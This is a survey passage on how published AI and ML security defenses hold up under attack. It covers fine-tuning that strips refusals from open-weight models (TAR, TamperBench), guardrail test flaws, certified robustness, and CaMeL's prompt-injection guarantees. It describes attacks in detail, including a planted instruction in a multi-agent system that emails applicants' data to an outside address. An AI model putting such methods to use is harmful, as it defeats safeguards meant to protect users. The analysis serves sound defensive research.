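Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a lot of computing power. Someone defending one of the twelve papers could object that it was about an ordinary user with a laptop, so an attack run on a cluster is outside its scope.

They reply that they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how many resources it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume a well-equipped attacker so that the result reflects the strength of the defense. They accept that a defense can legitimately rest on the difficulty of a calculation, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform, whereas an attacker can buy a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

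This is a good answer to a paper that set no limit, or whose only limit was that its authors happened to run an attack that used little compute. It is weaker against a paper whose limit the defender can enforce, such as the query limit in the distillation case.

The contest is also evidence against the objection that these defenses fell only to excessive computing power, because people defeated them by their own ingenuity and with limited feedback. Five hundred people are a considerable resource too, but a popular service will face at least that many.

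When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their choosing. Very little fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals, and the developer cannot revoke anyone's access. A defense can at most increase the resources an attacker needs, so a claim about such a defense has to state how much the attacker would need.

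### The dispute over tamper-resistant models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented a defense called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The attacker in its threat model has the weights and limited computing power, and attacks only by fine-tuning. The paper excludes jailbreaks. The limit on computing power is sensible because anyone with enough to repeat a large part of the model's original training could build an unrestricted model instead.

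TAR works by rehearsing attacks during training. It simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and then adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity small:

λ₁ · average over simulated attacks of *L*safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · *L*useful(θ)

*L*safety is high if the model is unsafe after an attack, and *L*useful is high if it has become bad at ordinary tasks. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

The main experiments tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The team measured that knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which pure guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them. TAR also lowered accuracy on a test of other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

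The original version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, with tests against 28 "adversaries". In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested that claim, along with a similar defense called RepNoise. They chose these two defenses because both papers had clear threat models and specified when the defense would fail. They used only the kind of attacker that each paper had described.

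In their simplest experiment, they repeated the original attacks five times, changing only the random elements of the training. The TAR paper's figures fell within the range of the new results, so the paper had not misreported them. But for each of three attacks, the best of the five runs raised the biology score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The paper had reported two of these attacks as complete failures and the other as a partial success, at about 45%. The best run is the one that matters for a security claim, because an attacker can discard the others.

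RepNoise failed in a similar way. Its original test switched off shuffling of the training examples. With shuffling on, the most successful of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three settings tested. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) had already described an attack that defeats the method and reported that the result depends heavily on the random starting point.

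The TAR paper recorded an attack that largely broke its defense, using a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It was one of 28 attacks tested, and the main results gave the average over all of them. That average understates the risk, because attackers will use whichever attack works. In the biology test, 20 of the 28 were also the same method applied to the same data with different settings.

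Qi and colleagues also questioned whether TAR had removed the knowledge. When they gave the first published TAR model the same biology questions in the chat format that the underlying model normally uses, its score rose from about 25% to above 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. For both TAR and RepNoise, training on harmless material could restore much of the suppressed ability, which suggests that the defenses had not removed it.

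The dispute has improved the claim. The revised TAR paper cites Qi and colleagues, thanks several of them for discussions, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, and reports tests against up to 26 attacks. It also says that protection varies against less compute-intensive forms of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues accept that such defenses may make attacks harder in some cases. They don't object to narrow claims, and they give burglary-resistant safes as an example. A safe with a TL-15 rating should withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes the rating to mean that the safe is unbreakable.

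In February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues published a larger comparison, *TamperBench*. It attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were published versions of Llama 3 with added defenses, including TAR. *TamperBench* scored harmful replies from 0 to 1 and required that an attack lower the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Without that requirement, a model too damaged to be useful could have counted as dangerous because it no longer refused.

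At least one attack raised each model's harmfulness above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected model, but it had already reduced the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three different models, and no defense withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. In these tests, TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

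Not all of these results refute the original papers. *TamperBench* measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while TAR's strongest claims were about removing knowledge. The TAR paper itself reported only a small benefit for refusals, with attacks succeeding 63.9% of the time after tampering instead of 72.5%. Several of the other defense papers assumed weaker attackers than those in the benchmark.

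Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. After they tuned the settings of a defense called Booster, it reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. Some narrow claims about tamper resistance may therefore be partly true, depending on the model, even though the same defenses give almost no protection against a determined attacker.

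Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, later defeated TAR and one other defense without fine-tuning, with success rates between 16% and 96%. They rightly regard these attacks as part of the threat from open weights, but the TAR paper claimed protection only against fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data so that an attacker has less to recover. The approach is promising but remains outside this record, and *TamperBench* did not focus on defenses of this kind. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls the idea the biggest advance in the field so far.

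### When the test helps the defense

Weak attacks are one cause of false claims. Another is a test that gives the defense information it would not have in use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests of guardrails, separate models that check a request and can block it before it reaches the main model.

When a protected system refuses a request, either the guardrail blocked it or the guardrail let it through and the main model refused. Papers usually report total refusals and credit the guardrail. The two kinds are easy to separate because a guardrail returns the same message each time it blocks something. Zhang and colleagues counted each kind for one guardrail and two main models, using 100 harmful requests in each test.

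When the request was in an image, the guardrail blocked none because it could read only text, and all the refusals came from the main model. When the request was disguised in text and the guardrail saw exactly what the attacker had sent, it blocked 28 to 30 requests and the main model refused another 34 to 44. The guardrail therefore accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped.

In the last version of the test, the guardrail was given the plain request behind the disguise. It blocked 98 out of 100, a share of 99%, and the attack success rate dropped from between 25% and 48% to 1%. No deployed guardrail could be given the plain request, because the attacker sends only the disguised text. A paper that tested its defense this way could report a 1% attack success rate against disguised requests even though the defense had never had to work out the request from the disguised text.

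Researchers can make this mistake without noticing. For a different defense, Zhang and colleagues found that the largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 once the defense could read only what the attacker had sent. The remaining 3 points could not be distinguished from chance. The published code for that defense had a single field for the prompt, so it could not separate the attacker's text from the original request. Four other published testing programs had the same gap, so anyone who reused the code unchanged would have repeated the error.

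The share measures how much of the blocking is attributed to the guardrail, not how safe the system is. A system whose guardrail blocks nothing may still be safe if the main model refuses everything. A share of 45% also doesn't mean that removing the guardrail would let through 45% more harmful requests, since the main model might have refused many of them anyway. To measure the effect of removing the guardrail, a tester has to run the same attacks with it switched off.

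### What has held up

The two ICLR defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not break both used adversarial training. The better known is the method of Madry and colleagues, which looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over permitted changes δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

*L* measures how wrong the model is about image *x*, whose true label is *y*. Each training step involves searching for the most damaging change within the budget (the inner part of the formula), then training the model to classify the changed image correctly (the outer part). The search is imperfect, but a strong attacker would use the same kind. TAR's formula is similar, but it averages over simulated attacks, whereas Madry and colleagues look for the worst one.

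Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for this method on small colour photographs, with changes limited to 0.031 per pixel, and found nothing to contradict the original paper. Eight years later, a model that Jung and Szyller trained in the same way kept about 51% accuracy under nearly the same limit. They used a different network and an ordinary attack, so the comparison is rough, but the method's accuracy has not collapsed as that of the other defenses did.

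The figure is also modest, and training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. The other surviving defense had an even lower claimed accuracy, about 16% at a budget of 0.015, which its authors had measured with a strong attack. Both claims survived partly because the authors had already attacked their own defenses and reported the reduced accuracy.

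Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson for language models, after finding that training against a fixed list of known attacks did not protect the models they tested. They argue that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when it includes a continuing search for new attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack that the search covers.

This success has not carried over to the systems that people use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) altered images to mislead six commercial image-reading models, and succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time with techniques known for more than a decade. These attacks did not break any published robustness claim, but they show that a 47% result on tiny photographs is far from a solution for commercial products.

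### What the choice of defenses does to the failure rate

| Study | Defenses | How chosen | Original threat model kept? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | Recent detection methods | Tried several levels of knowledge | All bypassed |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | All that qualified at one conference | Yes | 6 broken, 1 partly, 2 held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | For teaching value | Largely | All broken |
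| Qi and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | Clear threat models | Yes | Both broken |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | Well known and varied | Original tests, with some additions | All broken, most above 90% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | 5 published models, 7 methods reapplied | Range of tamper defenses | Often a stronger attacker | None withstood all attacks |

Only the 2018 study gives a failure rate for a defined group of papers, seven out of nine (78%). That rate is only a rough guide to other defenses. If the nine were a random sample of similar work, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. All seven failures also shared one underlying fault, so the papers were less independent than a random sample. Similarly, three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested used the same basic design, so their failures are weaker evidence than three independent failures would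 be.

The perfect scores in the other studies are harder to interpret. Researchers who want to demonstrate an attack have a reason to choose defenses they expect to break, and a team whose attack fails has little to publish, so defenses seem to fail more often than they do. Reports on single papers, such as Carlini's on a defense at IEEE S&P 2024, are even less useful for estimating a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other defenses people attacked without success.

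Other features of the selection have the opposite effect. Most of these defenses had passed peer review at competitive conferences, and Qi and colleagues deliberately chose papers with unusually clear claims. Less prominent defenses may well have had weaker tests. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* surveys 183 papers on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. (SoK, short for "systematization of knowledge", is a label for surveys in security research, and this paper is different from the jailbreak study mentioned earlier.) The survey covers nine major conferences from 2018 to 2025 and found that authors had almost never tested an attacker who knew about the defense. This is the most important test, though a claim that nobody has properly tested may still be true.

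A review cited by Hossain and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much papers exaggerate tamper resistance. It found that papers often report that their own defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the best defenses at several hundred, a gap of about ten times or more.

The 78% is also a minimum for the nine papers from 2018, because only one team had tried to break the two remaining defenses when Athalye and colleagues published.

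## What certified and "by design" guarantees cover

After failures like these, some researchers look for guarantees that a better attack cannot overturn. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack in a defined set. Defenses that work "by design" limit what an attacker can achieve even after fooling a model. An attacker can still succeed without breaking either kind of guarantee, because both cover less than the terms "certified" and "by design" suggest.

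### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing was the first method to certify classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it guarantees. The method starts from an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and handles one image at a time:

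1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the base classifier on every copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most common answer. This vote is a new classifier, the "smoothed" one.
4. Use the vote to compute a radius *r* within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change.

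The radius is

*r* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

*p*A is the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and *p*B is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and returns the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The radius is measured in Euclidean distance, not the max norm.

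Suppose σ is 0.5, the winning answer has a probability of 0.9, and the runner-up has a probability of 0.1. Then *r* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues identified the base classifier whose vote would change the most, and *r* is the distance at which even that classifier reaches a tie. In the example, a change of size 0.3 could at worst cut the winner's share from 90% to 75%. At 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee ends there. The answer may well stay the same beyond that point, but the vote share alone is not enough to prove it.

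Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. They accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that a radius was too large. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 labeled 67% of photographs correctly, and 49% were both labeled correctly and certified to that radius. For a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

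The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier's vote, so a company that certified that classifier but ran the base classifier to save computing power would have no guarantee. In daily use, the smoothed classifier votes over far fewer copies of the input than it does during certification, and it abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can therefore make it abstain often with a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote near a tie. The proof rules out a different answer but not an abstention, which matters for any system that always needs an answer.

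### How far a radius of 0.64 reaches

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly over all of them alters each value by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.42 of a grey level, and ordinary image files store only whole levels. An attacker can also concentrate the change, for instance by altering 100 values by 16 levels each.

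The certificate covers only a small fraction of the changes a max-norm budget usually allows. On this photograph, Jung and Szyller's budget of 8/255 per value would allow a change with a Euclidean size of about 12, roughly nineteen times the certified radius.

A small rotation also falls outside the certificate, for the same reason that a tilted 7 falls outside the digit claim. If the rotation changed 1,000 of the values by 0.1 each, its size would be about 3.2, though a person would hardly notice the difference. The classifier may still recognise the rotated photograph, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

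### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their argument has four premises:

1. A certificate bounds the distance from an image to the nearest image that gets a different answer.
2. The certified answer may be wrong, because the proof compares the model's answers with each other and never with the truth.
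3. An attacker may already have altered the image. If the change pushed it far enough into the wrong class, the altered image gets a certificate of its own.
4. Researchers know the right answers to their test images, but the operator of a working system does not.

An operator cannot tell from a certificate whether an image is clean or its label is correct, so a certificate alone does not establish security.

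The test case is a classifier that ignores its input. If it answers "cat" 75% of the time and "dog" otherwise, the vote is always "cat", and with σ at 0.5 the formula gives every image a radius of 0.34. These certificates are all true, since the vote never changes, but they are useless to anyone who wants to know what is in the picture.

The example supports the second and third premises, but it would not fool a reader of a research paper, because papers report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the answer is certified and correct. On a test with ten equally common classes, the classifier that labels every image "cat" would score 10%. The problem arises in use, when an operator sees a certificate for a single image whose correct label is unknown.

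A certificate is more informative than Cullen and colleagues suggest when they write that its absence is the only reliable information it offers. If an operator receives an image with a certified radius of 0.64, and an attacker changed it by less than that, then the original image also lies within the radius and would have had the same answer. That answer may be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker known to stay within the radius, but they object that an operator rarely knows this. The dispute is therefore partly about how realistic small-change threat models are.

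A certification theorem applies only to the classifier, kind of change and radius it specifies. Within those limits, no future attack can succeed if the proof is correct and the code matches it. The theorem does not show that the classifier's prediction is correct or that it will survive a rotation. Even a small guarantee of this kind would have benefited the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke.

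Cullen and colleagues consider a similar reply and grant that partial protection is still protection, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to drop their other precautions. They offer no study of operators as evidence, and call for research on how the wording affects expectations. Researchers, at least, show signs of overstating the guarantees. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) states that smoothing certificates allow the use of models "in safety-critical systems with confidence in their reliability", which doesn't follow from a theorem about small Euclidean changes. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes the radius as centred on a "clean input", but the theorem does not require the input to be clean, and an operator cannot check whether it is.

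Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees the radius knows that no smaller change will work and can start searching beyond it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### What CaMeL guarantees

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two emails, so designers of language-model agents look for guarantees about the agents' actions instead. The best-known example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the plans.

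Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, and send it. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes and fills in the name and address, but cannot use any tools. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, then runs the program.

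Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the agent to forward all the user's files. The line may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a name or an address, so it cannot add a step to the plan. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can do only what a plan based on trusted information allows. Untrusted text may still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows.

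The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The plan would stay the same, but the document would go to the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with its origin and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy might allow an email only if the recipient's address is trusted, and otherwise require the user's approval.

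This second protection is only as good as the policies. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of CaMeL's designers, states that separating the two models guarantees control flow but does not stop attacks on the data. Someone has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole task, such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before you finish". The paper proposes an extension that checks the complete plan before it runs. Both systems trust the user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools.

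### What it costs in completed tasks

The planning model has no access to the data, so it cannot change its plan when the notes are in an unexpected format. Policies also block some steps that the user wanted. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for prompt injection. Three later papers report much lower figures for CaMeL on the same benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the policies on and off. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each compared CaMeL with its own defense across the whole benchmark.

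| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 18 of 48, on each of two models | 32 and 34 of 48 with policies off | None in 588 completed runs |
| *Kairos*, policies on | 40% | 87% with no defense | 0.4% |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw | None in 629 |

All three papers present rival systems, so their authors had less reason than CaMeL's designers to get the best results from it. They also used different models. But the papers all report that CaMeL stops almost every attack in the benchmark and completes 30% to 40% of the tasks.

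In the banking tests, turning the policies off let through 5 attacks in 622 completed runs. The policies seem to have large drawbacks and prevent little against the fixed attacks in this test, but an attacker who knew they were off would target the data instead of the plan.

How many tasks the agent can still complete also depends on how strict the policies are. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a different system to enforce two policies on AgentDojo. Under a strict policy, which forbids important actions once untrusted content is involved, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks. Under a looser one, based on where each piece of data came from, it completed 62.5%. Some of the drop in completed tasks is hard to avoid. Garby and colleagues quote the designers of a similar defense, who found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

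Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to fit into this design, because the planner must foresee every window that might appear. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write large branching plans in advance, with no data policies. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without the defense.

### Attacks that CaMeL leaves out

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it, but an attacker has replaced the bill with a false one. The agent does what the user asked. According to Garby and colleagues, this is one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's designers place it outside their threat model. (The other was a scoring quirk that counted quoting a hotel review word for word as a successful attack.) The exclusion is reasonable because the user let the document decide whom to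 pay, though a customer who lost money this way would probably call it a prompt injection.

Another task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planner twice wrote a program that could carry out almost any instruction in the file, so the attack succeeded without departing from the plan.

Foerster and colleagues describe a subtler version they call branch steering. A web-browsing plan usually includes a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can draw a fake notice inside an advertisement, so that the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. Policies help little here, because the effect of a click depends on what is displayed at that point on the screen.

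The guarantee can also fail to carry over when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data and followed their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent messaged Julie and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A policy requiring a trusted recipient would probably not have helped, because the messaging agent had received the address from a source it trusted.

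Each agent kept to a plan based on what it had received as trusted, as CaMeL guarantees for a single agent. That guarantee doesn't extend to a system of several agents, though a company might well assume that a system built from protected agents is itself protected. On the team's benchmark, the rate of such attacks was 12.9% with no CaMeL agents and 0.2% with individual CaMeL agents. Keeping trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between the agents brought the rate to zero.

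### Comparing the title with the guarantee

In a passage that Willison quotes, "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" says that prompt injections "are not fully solved", although its title might suggest a theorem that rules them out. The paper, which introduces CaMeL, points to the burden of writing policies and to the risk that users who face constant approval requests will start agreeing to everything.

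The paper also has no formal proof of what its title claims. Garby and colleagues note that its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. The data protection therefore depends on the interpreter's code, in which Garby and colleagues found mistakes. For example, inserting untrusted text into a longer string could make it count as trusted.

They also describe a leak that is easy to miss. A program might mark a customer as rich, then remove the mark if the balance turns out to be low. When the balance is high, the removal step never runs, so the interpreter never labels the mark as secret. The program can then email the mark to anyone, revealing that the balance is high. An outside attacker cannot write the program, so this leak matters mainly if the planner produces such code.

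Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a language whose rules for tracking data have machine-checked proofs. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both when the task was to make a payment as a document instructed. To make such tasks possible, the agent can mark chosen data as acceptable before reading it. Without that ability, it blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks. A formal proof removes mistakes like those in CaMeL's interpreter, but it doesn't ensure that a bill is genuine.

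Other writers have described CaMeL more favorably than its designers do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with "comparable task performance", which is hard to reconcile with scores of 40% against 87%. *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, published by Schmidt Sciences, a funder of the work, states that CaMeL "fended off all known prompt injection attacks", but elsewhere on the same page says "nearly all".

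### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers have argued over this kind of wording for more than twenty years. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes started the dispute in 2004 with a paper titled *Another look at "provable security"*. *Another look* argues that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of encryption systems and leads to misleading papers. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem that researchers believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. The proof depends on a definition of the attacker, an exact description of the system and the assumption that the problem is hard.

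Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, distinguish two meanings of "proof". Most people expect a proved theorem to be certain, like Pythagoras's, and Koblitz and Menezes hold that provable security does not exist in that sense. For cryptographers, a proof depends on conditions that may fail in practice. Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call these proofs "arguments" because people feel entitled to question an argument.

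The theorist Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that Koblitz and Menezes's claims were "utterly wrong" and accused them of misunderstanding decades of research. Another cryptographer, Jonathan Katz, called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject proofs that fall short of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes now quote Katz with approval. They agree that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole classes of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. They also note that attackers can use a proof to avoid wasting time on the attacks it rules out, much as Cullen and colleagues say of certificates.

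Some theorists took their side. The blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) grants that Koblitz has "made some serious points". Its author recalls a colleague's formula meant to express that an operating system leaked no information. It turned out to be true of every mathematical function, so proving it showed nothing about the operating system. The certificates of the classifier that always answers "cat" have the same defect.

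Bluetooth pairing shows how much can depend on a detail. Two devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate. Each device then displays a six-digit number computed from the exchange, and the owner checks that the numbers match. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published what he called "a rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

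Bluetooth devices computed the six-digit number from the *x* coordinates alone. An attacker positioned between them could replace each *y* with zero without changing the displayed numbers, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the attacker knew. Lindell's proof had assumed that the number depended on both coordinates, in which case the attack would almost certainly have made the displayed numbers differ. Koblitz and Menezes argue that a security proof should ideally end with a statement for practitioners of exactly what the theorem guarantees. For Bluetooth, that would have meant stating how the six-digit number was assumed to be computed, so that an engineer could compare the assumption with the standard.

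## Whether the threat model matches the people who will attack

Assumptions about attackers are harder to check than assumptions about a protocol like Bluetooth, because attackers don't follow a standard. A robustness claim may be true of the attacker in the paper but of little use to someone protecting a product from different attackers.

### Few attackers need a change that nobody can see

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most work on small perturbations uses a threat model that doesn't match real attackers. The group included Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had helped to start that work. They found more than fifty papers that used nearly the same rules: the attacker receives a random image, may change it within a small limit, and wins if the model misclassifies it. Many of the papers presented this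 as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would attack under these rules and found none.

Attackers rarely have to make their changes subtle, though they may prefer to. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises the video, because viewers will put up with the result. A spammer writes each message from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble.

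The most common example in these papers was a stop sign, altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind knocks signs over too, so the car's designers have to plan for missing signs.

The usual rules also don't cover attacks that use unaltered images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they increase the number of ordinary errors. The adversarially trained model that Jung and Szyller tested misclassified about 19% of ordinary photographs, so an attacker would need about five tries on average, compared with about twenty against a model that is 95% accurate.

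Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his dissent. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He advised estimating how often attackers will be present and choosing a model accordingly. In one comparison of an undefended model with two defended ones, one defended model was better than the undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and the other defended model was never the best choice.

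### Whether the toy problem leads to the real one

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper treated small changes as an easily scored toy problem, in the hope that the solution would carry over to other problems. The toy problem is defensible even if no attacker follows its rules, because if researchers cannot stop someone who may change each pixel only slightly, they can hardly stop someone who may change anything.

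This argument depends on the simple problem still being unsolved, and it is. Under attack, the adversarially trained models described earlier misclassify about half of the small photographs.

It also assumes that a real attacker can do everything the toy attacker can. Someone who uploads an image file can, because they control every pixel, but someone who has to print a sticker and attach it to a sign in changing light, or who never sees the model's answers, can't. Such attackers have more freedom in some ways and less in others, so a model that fails against the toy attacker may still withstand them.

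The weakest assumption is that the model must be defended without help from the system around it. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that all 31 defenses against adversarial examples in an IBM software library work on the model or its inputs. A real product also has account limits, logs and staff who can react. Attackers without the weights usually have to send the model many strange queries, and Eykholt and colleagues report that simple detection methods can stop existing attacks at that stage. Defending a whole product may therefore be easier than defending a model alone. Eykholt and colleagues accept that such detection won't suit every application. Most existing attacks also aren't designed to hide their queries, and an attacker who spread them over many accounts would be harder to notice.

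Even a solution to the toy problem may not protect against other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier of Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken at its budget of 0.3. When they ignored the budget and changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a line across each image at a random angle, and it took a median of six tries to fool the model. These attacks are outside the defense's threat model, but they are evidence against the hope that resistance to small changes brings resistance to others.

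The toy problem of small changes is therefore more useful for showing that a model is weak than for showing that it is safe. A model that fails the small-change test probably won't withstand a skilled attacker who controls the whole input, unless something else protects it, but one that passes may still fail on an image with a line drawn across it.

### What attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a security company whose system examines images of web pages to detect phishing, which uses fake pages to steal passwords.

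In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these by eye to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were simply unlike anything in the system's training data.

The tricks on the 100 pages were simple, and some pages used several. Attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues saw no sign of gradient calculations, though they note that only the attacker could know for certain.

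The study's sample would miss successful gradient attacks, because analysts see only the pages that the system is unsure about, and such an attack would make it confident that a fake page is harmless. The study is therefore weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare, though it is good evidence that simple tricks are common and cause real trouble.

Attackers also have an economic reason to use simple tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the main cost is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Berlin saw no reason to prioritize adversarial examples because many easier attacks already got through. He made these comments in 2022, and AI models that write code have since made this kind of engineering much cheaper.

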